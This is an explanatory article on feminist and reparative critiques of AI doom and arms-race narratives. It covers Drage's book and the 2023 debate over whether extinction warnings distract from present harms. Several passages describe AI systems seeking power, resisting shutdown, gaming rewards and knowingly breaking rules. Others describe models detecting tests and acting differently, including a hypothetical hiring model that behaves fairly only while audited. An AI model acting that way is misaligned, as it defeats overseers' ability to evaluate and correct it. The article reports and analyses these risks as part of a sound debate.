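# Feminist and reparative critiques of AI doom narratives

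## What the doom and arms-race stories say, and the theories used to criticise them

Feminist and reparative critiques of AI doom narratives are arguments against a family of stories about the future of artificial intelligence. In one, advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity or take control from it. Critics call this a doom narrative, a phrase seldom used by the people who tell the story. In another, the arms-race narrative, a country or company must build advanced AI first because otherwise a rival will. Critics who draw on feminist theory, the debate over reparations for slavery and colonialism, and climate politics object that both stories draw attention away from questions that are already urgent, such as who does the poorly paid work behind AI systems and who breathes the exhaust of the power plants that run them. Many researchers who study how to prevent AI catastrophes reply that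 the two sets of concerns support each other.

### The two stories

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The standard argument that AI poses such a risk has four steps.

1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.
2. Those systems will pursue aims that differ from the ones their makers intended.
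3. Almost whatever the aims are, power, resources and protection from shutdown will help to achieve them, so the systems will seek these things.
4. People will be unable to stop them, and humanity will die out or lose control of its future.

Much of the case for step 1 rests on the use of AI in AI research. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which each generation of systems helps to build a better one. They see its early stages in the coding agents that AI engineers now use. *The Problem* (2025), a statement by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. On this view, nothing about the human level would make progress stop there.

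Step 2 is known as the alignment problem. Training rewards a system for what it does, and trainers mostly cannot see why it does it. Many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour in new conditions. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for reproduction and left them with a taste for sugar. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a version of the argument in which training on human ratings itself encourages systems to game their reward, form unwanted aims and look for power. Some of this is already visible. Rendall and colleagues argue that systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also note that leading models can often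 detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result.

Step 3 does not require malice. In MIRI's example, a machine whose goal is to move a ball up a hill treats a person in its path like a wall, and its own shutdown as another obstacle. Philosophers disagree about how far this generalises. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out the claim that rational agents with most possible goals tend towards power-seeking, and names two sceptics, Gallow and Thorstad. Gallow accepts that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any purpose but doubts that power is one of them. Thorstad examined formal arguments for the claim and found that they do not support serious worry about catastrophe. Neither tries to prove that AI systems would not seek power. Even if the claim is right, the argument also needs the premise that developers cannot reliably train the tendency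 out before release.

The usual reasoning for step 4 is that a system much cleverer than people could copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to leave it switched on. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind speakers' opinions on AI risk, records the whole chain, from misaligned superintelligence to catastrophe, 14 times among 12 speakers.

Estimates of how likely all this is vary widely. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe.

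*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Dangerously powerful systems could prove too hard to build, people could ban the research, the systems' goals could keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is the product of their four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have already failed. If each chance is 50%, the probability of doom is about 6%. If each is 90%, it is about 66%. A sceptic who is nearly certain that any one safeguard will work can therefore put the total close to zero. Someone who estimates 6% accepts that AI poses an existential risk but is not telling a doom narrative, because doom narratives present catastrophe as likely. Critics often target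 both positions at once.

In the arms-race story, the first country to build superintelligence can dominate the world, so the United States has to get there before China, and any rule that slows it down is itself a danger. Donald Trump's version, which Rendall and colleagues quote, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They use the doom story to criticise this one, arguing that racing makes countries cut corners on safety and so makes loss of control more likely. The two stories therefore tend to support opposing policies, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

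### The critics' tools

Situated knowledge is the feminist thesis that people produce all knowledge from a social position, which shapes what they notice. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacked the "god trick", her term for pretending to see everything from nowhere. One of her examples is a National Geographic Society anniversary volume that presented colour photographs of the outer planets as plain recordings, although technicians had rebuilt them from digital signals and enhanced the colours. One can question a probability of doom for "humanity" in the same way, by asking who worked it out, from what position, and what is hard to see from there.

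Haraway also rejected relativism, the idea that every view is as good as any other, and called it a god trick too. She warned that the standpoints of the oppressed "are not 'innocent' positions", but she preferred them because people who have been subjected to power are more likely to spot the trick. Her thesis therefore cannot show that a forecast of extinction is false, but it gives a reason to hold both forecasters and their critics answerable for their claims.

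Intersectionality is the analysis of how race, gender, class and other forms of disadvantage combine. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) began from a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in seniority-based layoffs. The court would not let the women sue as Black women. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, all of them white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the women join another race case against the company. Crenshaw compared their position to standing at a crossroads, where an accident can come from any direction or from several at once. The same problem applies to any large category, including "humanity", because the total can look tolerable while one group within it does very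 badly.

The ethics of care, a moral theory that feminist philosophers developed, starts from people's dependence on one another and evaluates conduct by how well it sustains those relationships. Someone who applies it will ask who is looking after whom before asking how to keep a machine under control. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, see an ethics of care in the philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. DAIR counts taking part in a study as labour that researchers should pay for, and it involves community members from the choice of problem through to publication.

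Reparative justice is the view that past and continuing wrongs create duties to repair, beyond a duty to treat people equally from now on. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò defends a "constructive" version in his book *Reconsidering Reparations*. Most theorists of reparations want to make amends in the present or restore what was taken, according to the Munk School's summary of his argument, but Táíwò treats reparations as a matter of distribution. His LPE Project essay of the same name describes them as a future-oriented project of building a just social order. In an example quoted by Portside, he says that appreciating the weight of history will not protect New Orleans from the next hurricane. Anyone who wants to repair the damage there has to deal with the canals, levees and seawalls that earlier generations built.

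Climate justice is the part of climate politics concerned with who causes, suffers from and should pay for environmental damage. The usual example is a low-lying country that has emitted very little and now has to pay for sea defences. A review of Táíwò's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his view that a serious reparations project "must focus on climate justice", because no one can promote justice now without facing a warming planet. African Business' *What form should slavery and colonialism reparations take?* (2025) quotes his claim that the present system "distributes risk and vulnerability according to the patterns" that empire established.

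Táíwò cares about the coming decades as much as any forecaster does, but he adds that history has already done much to determine who a future danger is likely to harm. His argument therefore doesn't fit a common picture of the AI dispute, in which critics focus on the present and safety researchers on the future.

### Three groups of AI stories

Scholars of science and technology call stories of this kind sociotechnical imaginaries, which the sociologist of science Sheila Jasanoff defined as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people attach to science and technology. A forecast becomes an imaginary when ministries, funders and companies start to organise their work around it. Oldenburg and Papyshev stretch the definition a little, since extinction is not a desirable future, and use it to compare three groups that compete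 to define AI risk. They read one manifesto from each: MIRI's *The Problem*, DAIR's research philosophy, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen represents the accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

| Group | Text | Future in view | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | MIRI | Misaligned superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity | Governments jointly, with a global "off switch" |
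| Accelerationism | Andreessen | Growth and abundance, with stagnation as the enemy | Entrepreneurs in free markets |
| Critical AI scholarship | DAIR | Technology that serves marginalised communities, which may refuse it | Communities and grassroots movements |

In his manifesto, Andreessen attacks the existential-risk agenda. He treats precaution as an obstacle to progress and compares worries about AI to Frankenstein and the Terminator. Any influence he has had in Washington is therefore poor evidence that doom narratives have power there. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make this mistake in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI, when they write that his ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policy.

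Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three groups are determinists, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt that group's remedy. This describes the tone of the texts better than their logic. MIRI's 90% forecast explicitly assumes no strong policy response, which makes it a reason to act. DAIR could make the same defence. Oldenburg and Papyshev also use only one text per group, and MIRI's views are at the extreme end of its group. Many people who take existential risk seriously would give a much lower number. Some institutions also don't fit into a single group. The UK's AI Security Institute, as Oldenburg and Papyshev note, works on both loss of control and bias.

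They recommend pragmatism instead, in which regulators watch what AI systems actually do, run trials and revise the rules. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no second chance, but reply that nuclear regulators did learn from accidents and near misses. They leave open whether AI is similar enough to nuclear power for the comparison to hold, and much of the disagreement between the critics and the safety researchers depends on that question. If dangerous systems give plenty of small warnings first, close attention to present harms is also good preparation for larger ones.

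### Four separate claims

Critics make at least four different claims against doom narratives, and they often make them in the same breath.

- The attention claim: talk of extinction draws attention, money or legislation away from present harms, meaning the damage that AI systems and their supply chains already do. This is also called the distraction argument, and critics pressed it hard after the open letters of 2023.
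- The power claim: the story gives influence to the people and companies who tell it.
- The priority claim: the story ranks some people's catastrophes above other people's.
- The plausibility claim: the catastrophe in the story is too unlikely, or too poorly supported, to guide policy.

Any one of these four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose the risk is real and the people who warn of it gain nothing and value every life equally, but a parliament with time for one technology bill takes up theirs and drops a bill on biased welfare software. Then only the attention claim is true. Now suppose a company founder gives the same sound and impartial warning, and newspapers respond by covering every kind of AI harm more closely, but ministers let the founder draft licensing rules that shut out smaller rivals. Then only the power claim is true. Only the priority claim is true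 if a donor with no political influence funds work on a real risk, using money that would never have gone to present harms, but explains that a flood in a poor country matters less because civilisation elsewhere would recover. Finally, if a philosopher with equal concern for everybody publishes an argument for doom that nobody reads and in which step 3 is wrong, only the claim that the argument fails is true.

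Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Testing the attention claim means comparing coverage, funding and bills with what would have happened without the warnings, which is always partly guesswork. Testing the power claim means looking at who got a seat, a contract or an exemption. The plausibility claim depends on the four steps of the risk argument. Bareis and colleagues found many bold and unsupported claims in the papers they read, which counts against those papers. But they searched only peer-reviewed work, in September 2024, and they say themselves that the debate goes on mostly in blogs, books and commentaries. Their sample may miss the strongest versions of the argument, and it doesn't include evidence from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

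The claims affect one another. Time that legislators spend on the risk is wasted if the risk is imaginary, but if it is real, that time has to be weighed against the other problems they could work on. Evidence about a speaker's power is a reason to doubt the speaker, but it doesn't refute an argument that listeners can check for themselves. Most legislators cannot check the argument about AI risk and take a figure like MIRI's 90% largely on trust, so who is speaking, and from what position, matters much more to them than to a specialist.

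Evidence can do least to settle the claim about priority, because that claim concerns what ought to count. Some people who fear extinction are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and they can openly defend ranking some catastrophes above others. But a person can also want to prevent extinction simply because it would kill everyone now alive, including the people on whose behalf the critics write.

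## Eleanor Drage's "What If We Got AI Right?"

Eleanor Drage is an AI ethics researcher at the University of Cambridge who has also written a study of women's science fiction. Profile Books published her book *What If We Got AI Right?* in July 2026. It combines feminism, reparative justice and climate politics in one argument for general readers. The subtitle is *How to stop catastrophising and build an ethical future*, but she argues against utopian stories about AI as well as apocalyptic ones.

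### The argument

According to the publisher's summary, *What If We Got AI Right?* argues that people are confused about what AI is and whether it is leading to a utopia or an apocalypse. Both obsessions "thwart efforts to make meaningful change" in an industry that already has serious problems. The book attributes the AI arms race to a particular culture, whose products range from billionaires trying to cheat death to biased police algorithms and governments under the influence of technology firms. It argues that people therefore need to rethink what AI is for, and that they can build a better future with it only by bringing feminism, reparative justice and climate politics into the debate.

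This argument begins with the attention claim, for which the evidence is mixed. A Canterbury bookshop's notice for a festival event with Drage, *What If We Got AI Right?*, describes a world "obsessed with whether AI will destroy humanity". But four months before the book came out, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, by observing that people had stopped talking about the subject and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. If the obsession had already faded and the industry's problems remained, doom talk was probably not the main obstacle to reform. However, ministers and funders may have kept worrying about extinction after the public lost interest.

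The hope of cheating death gives people a fairly direct reason to race to build AI. If superintelligence would cure ageing, every year of delay means more deaths, possibly including the investor's own. Farrell's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026), a review of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, lists perfect health and immortality among Eliezer Yudkowsky's hopes. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is also one of the people most convinced that AI will kill everyone.

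Drage discussed this culture in *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an earlier episode of The Good Robot, the podcast she presents with the Cambridge researcher Kerry McInerney. Schuster and Woods wrote *Calamity Theory* (2021), a critique of research on existential risk. Drage suggested that the investors who worry about such risks care mostly about the end of intelligence, and not necessarily of human life. Schuster pointed to an early definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which concerns the destruction of "Earth originating intelligent life" or of its potential. Read literally, this definition doesn't clearly cover the replacement of humanity by a thriving machine civilisation, since the machines would also be intelligent and come from Earth. But the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on that definition, and MIRI's warning is plainly about the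 death of people.

A wish for immortality is also an odd explanation for a doom narrative. Someone who hopes AI will let him live forever has a motive to believe it will go well, but Yudkowsky wants the research stopped. The wish could still explain the belief, common to the utopian and apocalyptic stories, that AI will become enormously powerful. That belief now has other support, including the coding agents that already help build their successors.

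Woods found it ironic that transhumanists want to become superintelligent but fear superintelligence more than anything else. These attitudes are compatible, because a patient can want an operation and also fear dying in it. Schuster's emphasis on consent and participation is a stronger objection, since most of humanity never agreed to the pursuit of superintelligence.

In the same episode, McInerney said it was also ironic that leaving the body behind would take huge amounts of mining, construction and energy to benefit a few, while climate change harms the poorest most. Kate Crawford made a similar case in *Atlas of AI* (2021). According to Evangelical Focus' *'Atlas of AI' by Kate Crawford*, she rejects both "techno-utopianism" and "techno-dystopianism", and looks at the people who mine the materials and work in Amazon's warehouses. *Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark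 Graham and Callum Cant, follows individual workers, including Mercy, a content moderator who reviews Facebook posts. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, summarises the book's finding that AI depends on these workers, who have little control over what they contribute to and sometimes little understanding of it.

Muldoon and his co-authors use the term "infrastructural power" for the control that large companies get from owning data centres, undersea cables and AI chips. This suggests one way that firms could come to control the institutions meant to regulate them (state capture) without bribery. A government that rents its computing from three or four companies will find it hard to threaten them.

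Safety researchers can also use an account of AI's physical parts. MIRI's global "off switch" is conceivable only because the most advanced AI needs scarce chips housed in large buildings, which inspectors can find.

The speakers on the podcast approached reparative questions through history. McInerney said that people still do not see the famines of the British Empire as an existential risk to the groups that suffered them. The famines don't qualify under the usual definition, because humanity survived. But if the destruction of a people counts, existential catastrophes have already happened many times, and researchers can study who caused them and who profited. Schuster made a similar point about animals. He said that few writers on existential risk mention animal extinctions, although these are the best available record of how a species disappears. He and Woods quote the Indigenous activist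 Winona LaDuke, who argues that no animal dies out without people also being oppressed.

History of this kind can show who is likely to be hurt first and how people with power have treated those without it. It is less informative about whether a machine would seek power, because the empires it describes were run by people. Schuster also objected that people have never managed to align their values with one another, let alone with animals. That is true, but it concerns whose aims an AI system should serve. The alignment problem comes first, and safety researchers have not yet solved it. If they do, the choice of aims will matter much more, because the system will carry them out.

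The journalist Carole Cadwalladr, who endorsed the book, writes that Drage proposes ways to "shift power back to the people" and would not leave AI to the experts. Another endorser, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, praises its account of people who are already acting. Drage also works on regulation, leading a project that helps companies respond to the EU's AI Act, according to the University of Cambridge's *Eleanor Drage*. The word "only" in the publisher's summary is too strong, because a competition authority could break up a cloud computing monopoly, and a trade union could win data labellers a raise, without any theory of reparations. The three traditions add a view about which of these things to do first and who should take part in the decisions.

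### The research behind the book

In each episode of the podcast The Good Robot, guests discuss what good technology is, whether it is possible and what feminism can contribute. Woods said good technology should reduce inequality. Schuster talked about how people relate to technology, and hoped that AI itself would practise consent. Drage and McInerney turned the podcast into an edited book of the same name, published in 2024, according to Machine Ethics' *Good tech with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney*.

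They had already co-edited *Feminist AI* (2023), an academic collection on algorithms, data and intelligent machines. In one chapter, the sociologists Judy Wajcman and Erin Young connect the shortage of women in AI jobs with the bias in AI products. Drage has studied the same workforce. Her University of Cambridge page, *Dr Eleanor Drage*, lists a paper on AI engineers and their "cult of curiosity", which examines the qualities the profession prizes and the barriers to diversity in it. Such research is probably better evidence of how most AI products take shape than the dreams of billionaires are.

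The clearest set of working rules in this literature comes from Lauren Klein and Catherine D'Ignazio. Their book *Data Feminism* (2020) gave seven principles for data science. In a paper of 2024, *Data Feminism for AI*, they restated the seven for AI research and proposed two more, on the environment and consent. In brief, researchers should:

- examine power, by asking who gains from a system and who pays for it;
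- challenge power where it is unequal, as well as describing it;
- rethink binaries and hierarchies, such as the division of people into male and female;
- elevate emotion and embodiment, treating feeling and bodily experience as sources of knowledge;
- consider context, because data always come from particular social conditions;
- embrace pluralism, by combining many perspectives and giving weight to local ones;
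- make labour visible, including the work that users never see;
- take account of environmental impact;
- take consent seriously, both from the people whose data a system uses and from those it affects.

### Two principles applied to a hiring tool

Drage has studied software that scores recorded job interviews. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), she and McInerney, who then published as Mackereth, examined vendors' promises to remove race and gender from hiring. They argued that race and gender are not separate attributes that an engineer can delete, because they affect how an employer interprets everything else about a candidate. Cambridge students working with them built a simple personality-scoring tool, and the scores it gave the same person changed with the lighting and background.

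A safety evaluator would test the AI model underneath such a product. Could it help someone to make a weapon or break into a computer network? Does it deceive its testers or resist shutdown? An interview scorer with no access to other systems would probably pass. A fairness auditor would compare how often different groups get through. US regulators use a rule of thumb in which a group's success rate should be at least four fifths of the best-performing group's. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool passes these numbers:

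| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 | 50 | 90 of 200 |
| Black | 50 | 30 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 90 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 170 of 400 |

Women succeed 40% of the time and men 45%, a ratio of 0.89, which is acceptable under the rule. The ratio between Black and white applicants is the same. But Black women succeed only 30% of the time, against 50% for white women and Black men, a ratio of 0.6. Checking sex and race separately misses this disparity, which is the problem Crenshaw identified in the General Motors case. New York City now applies this intersectional idea by requiring auditors of hiring software to check combined groups as well as separate ones.

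The principle of examining power covers more than the audit does. Even if the vendor adjusts the tool until all four groups succeed equally often, someone still chose the employees whose interviews define a good score, and a rejected applicant may be unable to find out why or to appeal. If most of a city's employers in a trade buy the same product, a person with an unusual voice or a facial palsy could fail the interview at all of them, whereas separate human interviewers would at least make different mistakes. The audit can't detect repeated rejection across employers because it measures groups within one company.

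The principle of making labour visible draws attention to the people who labelled the training recordings by watching thousands of faces and marking them as confident or nervous. An analyst would ask what the labellers earned, and whether the same expression looks confident in both Manila and Manchester. Whether the scores are meaningful depends partly on that second question, so the principle can improve the product as well as the labellers' pay. Job applicants work too, without pay, when they rehearse for a camera because no recruiter will meet them.

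A feminist analysis can also miss deceptive behavior that a safety evaluator would look for. If the hiring tool runs on a model that can detect when it is being tested, it could treat the four groups equally during the audit and unequally the next day. Anyone who relies on bias audits therefore has a reason to care about research on deceptive AI.

### Reception

The publisher's page carries the usual warm endorsements. Muldoon calls the book's vision "democratic and feminist", and the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles writes that Drage takes apart prophecies of apocalypse and transcendence. Several endorsers are Drage's allies. Hayles has been a guest on The Good Robot, and Drage makes TikTok videos for Cadwalladr's data rights campaign. Their praise shows that critics of the industry recognise the book as part of their tradition. It is poor evidence of how well the book would persuade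 someone who fears extinction, and none of the endorsers writes from that position.

### Answering the argument or changing the question

According to the publisher's summary, Drage explains where the stories come from and what harm they do, then asks what AI should be for. The case described there does not challenge any of the four steps of the existential-risk argument. Schuster and Woods (2021) take a similar approach in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, when they complain that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means. Such a discussion may well fill a gap in the literature, but it would not make a dangerous machine safer.

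An author can write about who benefits from AI without first proving that AI won't cause a catastrophe, and the people who are left out will be glad of it. She has a further defence if AI researchers talk only about catastrophe. But when she tells readers to stop catastrophising, she is giving advice about the risk itself. That advice is good only if catastrophe is unlikely or if worrying about it does no good, and she has to argue for one or the other.

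The historian Rutger Bregman thinks many people on the left have skipped this step. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he compares the left's "AI denial" with the right's climate denial twenty years ago. The comparison is unfair to Drage in one respect, since nobody who writes about AI firms capturing the state thinks AI is unimportant. It also overstates the agreement among experts, who are much more divided about extinction from AI than climate scientists were about warming in 2006. But it is still awkward for Drage's case, which is built partly on climate politics. Climate campaigners spent decades asking people to act on forecasts of harm that had mostly not happened yet, and they did not regard this as a distraction from existing pollution.

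A reader can accept the forecast and keep most of Drage's politics. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely treats existential risks from AI as real and argues that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. He stretches the term by including extreme disruption of the labour market among these risks, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that. If a few companies are building something that could kill everyone, their hold over governments is even more alarming than if they were only selling biased software.

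The Canterbury notice calls Drage's question "far more urgent" than whether AI will destroy humanity, and also more "actionable". It is plausibly more actionable, since a city council can cancel a contract for hiring software this month. Urgency is harder to establish, because it depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how soon it could come. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can reasonably set it aside. But giving each of four safeguards an even chance of failing puts the risk at 6%, and it is hard to see what could be far more urgent than that. People would also have to deal with that risk to get AI right.

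## The extinction warnings of 2023 and whether they distract from present harms

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, hundreds of AI researchers and executives warned publicly that the technology could end in disaster for humanity. Critics replied within days that the warnings were themselves harmful because they drew attention away from people whom AI systems were already hurting. At first neither side had much evidence about that effect. Researchers have since tried to measure it, and most of their findings count against the critics. But the best of this research covers public opinion, and the critics were at least as worried about ministers and funders.

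### The warnings and the first replies

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter's signatories, who now number more than 31,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Only two of its four rhetorical questions concern machines that replace people or escape their control, while the others concern propaganda and the loss of jobs. The signatories also wanted watermarks for AI-generated media, liability for the harm AI causes, and institutions to help democracies cope with economic disruption.

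In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading scientists and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes misuse and misinformation as immediate risks, and extinction as a danger that governments also need to confront.

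The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected at once in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that the harms of AI "are real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had themselves proposed watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas. They therefore objected more to the letter's account of AI risk than to the policies it recommended. A watermarking law prompted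 by the letter would have helped with a present harm that they had already written about.

Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Gebru later traced such warnings to a family of ideologies that she and Émile Torres named TESCREAL.

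Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, called the extinction warnings science fiction dressed up as science and urged people to focus on today's problems. Critics revived the charge in September 2026, when AI companies issued warnings of their own. The June 2023 Nature editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

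Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attacked the science in Scientific American, complaining that too much AI research comes from company laboratories or from academics with industry funding. They singled out a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4. The pause letter had cited that paper as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. Bender and Hanna may have been right about the paper's methods, but the letter has been more accurate than its critics about where capabilities were heading.

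### Whose danger counts

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began warning that AI could destroy humanity. On CNN he said the concerns Timnit Gebru had raised were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper about AI's harms to marginalised people.

In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, an interviewer asked Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, about Hinton's remark. Whittaker left Google in 2019 after organising workers against a military drone contract. She says the company pushed her out, but Google denies this. She replied that AI's present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, and that it was stunning to hear anyone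 deny that these harms are existential. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me."

She made the point more broadly in a Slate interview, which *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes at length. She argued that treating a risk as big enough to care about only when it also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that "the threats to people who are minoritized and harmed now don't matter" until then.

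Whittaker's objection is about moral priority, so it would hold even if the warnings of 2023 had drawn no attention away from present harms. If the warnings had doubled the funding for work on biased software, for example, she could still object to ranking harms in a way that makes a wrongful arrest count for little because it ruins only one life.

Extinction would also kill the people Whittaker speaks for, so a warning about it need not come from fear for men like Hinton. A person can reject the rule she attacks, weigh every harm by how many people it affects and how badly, and still rank extinction as the worst. But this doesn't excuse the way Hinton made his comparison. He could have held that view without telling a woman who lost her job over documented harms that her subject was less serious.

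In Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), 16 women and nonbinary experts, including Gebru, also criticised journalists for relying on wealthy white men from North America and Western Europe to explain the dangers of AI. They called Hinton's remarks the latest episode in a long history of ignoring alarms from anyone but masculine technology executives. They can be right about this even if Hinton is right about AI, and editors could fix the problem by quoting other experts alongside him.

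Whittaker also made a causal claim, telling Fast Company that fear of a conscious machine was distracting people from the handful of corporations that control the technology. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized—it's worse than that* (Meyer, 2023) reported that she went further in a speech in Berlin a few weeks later, saying she suspected an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and surveillance. That claim needs more evidence because it concerns motive as well as effect. Meyer also noted that Marc Andreessen, the accelerationist investor, dismissed the extinction warnings that same week as unscientific and likely to produce a cartel of government-approved AI companies. Rejecting the warnings therefore does not necessarily lead people to discuss the exploitation of data workers.

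### The argument in premises

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, a sentence or two at a time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assembled it into a form that people can check:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. Technology executives come to dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks. Political leaders aim their bills at future AI.
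2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues doubt every part of the first one:

| Claimed effect | Their reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
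| Executives dominate debate | Many academics and politicians signed the extinction statement too, and executives have long had this influence in other industries, where they usually play risks down |
| Companies talk about the future | Present failures hurt their brands, so Google quickly withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures |
| Politicians legislate for the future | In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

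The reply about investment is convincing. The one about legislation is weaker than it looks, because a veto doesn't show how many months legislators had already spent on the bill. Swoboda and colleagues also needlessly make the argument depend on four effects, when the loss of a single important bill on present harms would be a serious distraction.

The distraction argument depends mainly on premise 2. Extinction warnings could have caused all four effects without taking attention or resources away from present harms. A government might pass a law on future AI in time that it would otherwise have spent on farm subsidies. To get from "extinction receives more attention" to "present harms receive less", the critic has to assume that the two draw on the same fixed supply. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that rules on current harms may also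 reduce existential risk. They accept that some trade-offs exist. A developer who worries about bias may want to spend money on cleaning the training data, which a colleague who worries about loss of control may consider useless. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the paper lays out its argument step by step, so readers can judge it without trusting him.

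### Is attention a fixed supply?

The fullest defence of premise 2 is *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They argued that institutions have limited capacity. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every risk at once, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to concentrate on a few subjects. On this account, once prominent scientists declare extinction a global priority, regulators and researchers will follow them.

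Richards and colleagues then argued that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true." They reasoned that a rogue AI would have to pass several checkpoints before it could kill everyone. For example, it would probably need people to build its power plants, and might have to manipulate them into doing so. Public education about manipulation by today's systems, and software that detects it, would also help guard against this.

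Their best examples concern the content of rules. A regulator who fears an uncontrollable AI might restrict the open release of models and training data, which could make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies, two of the critics' main worries. Even a parliament with unlimited time would face this conflict, because it would still have to decide whether companies may publish their models.

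Richards and colleagues were willing to see research on existential risk from AI continue, but objected to ranking that risk with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They compared it to an asteroid strike, which is possible but so improbable that it gets little funding. Their case rests largely on the claim that extinction by a rogue AI is "extremely unlikely", and anyone who thinks the risk is much higher will reject the comparison.

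Several people who worry about extinction have answered that limited attention means some subject must get less coverage, but it need not be a related one. Nobody complains that news reports on hospital infections distract from hospital waiting lists. If readers are interested in hospitals, a newspaper is likely to print more about both and drop a story about house prices. Because people take cues from others about what matters, concern about extinction could similarly draw attention to AI's present harms.

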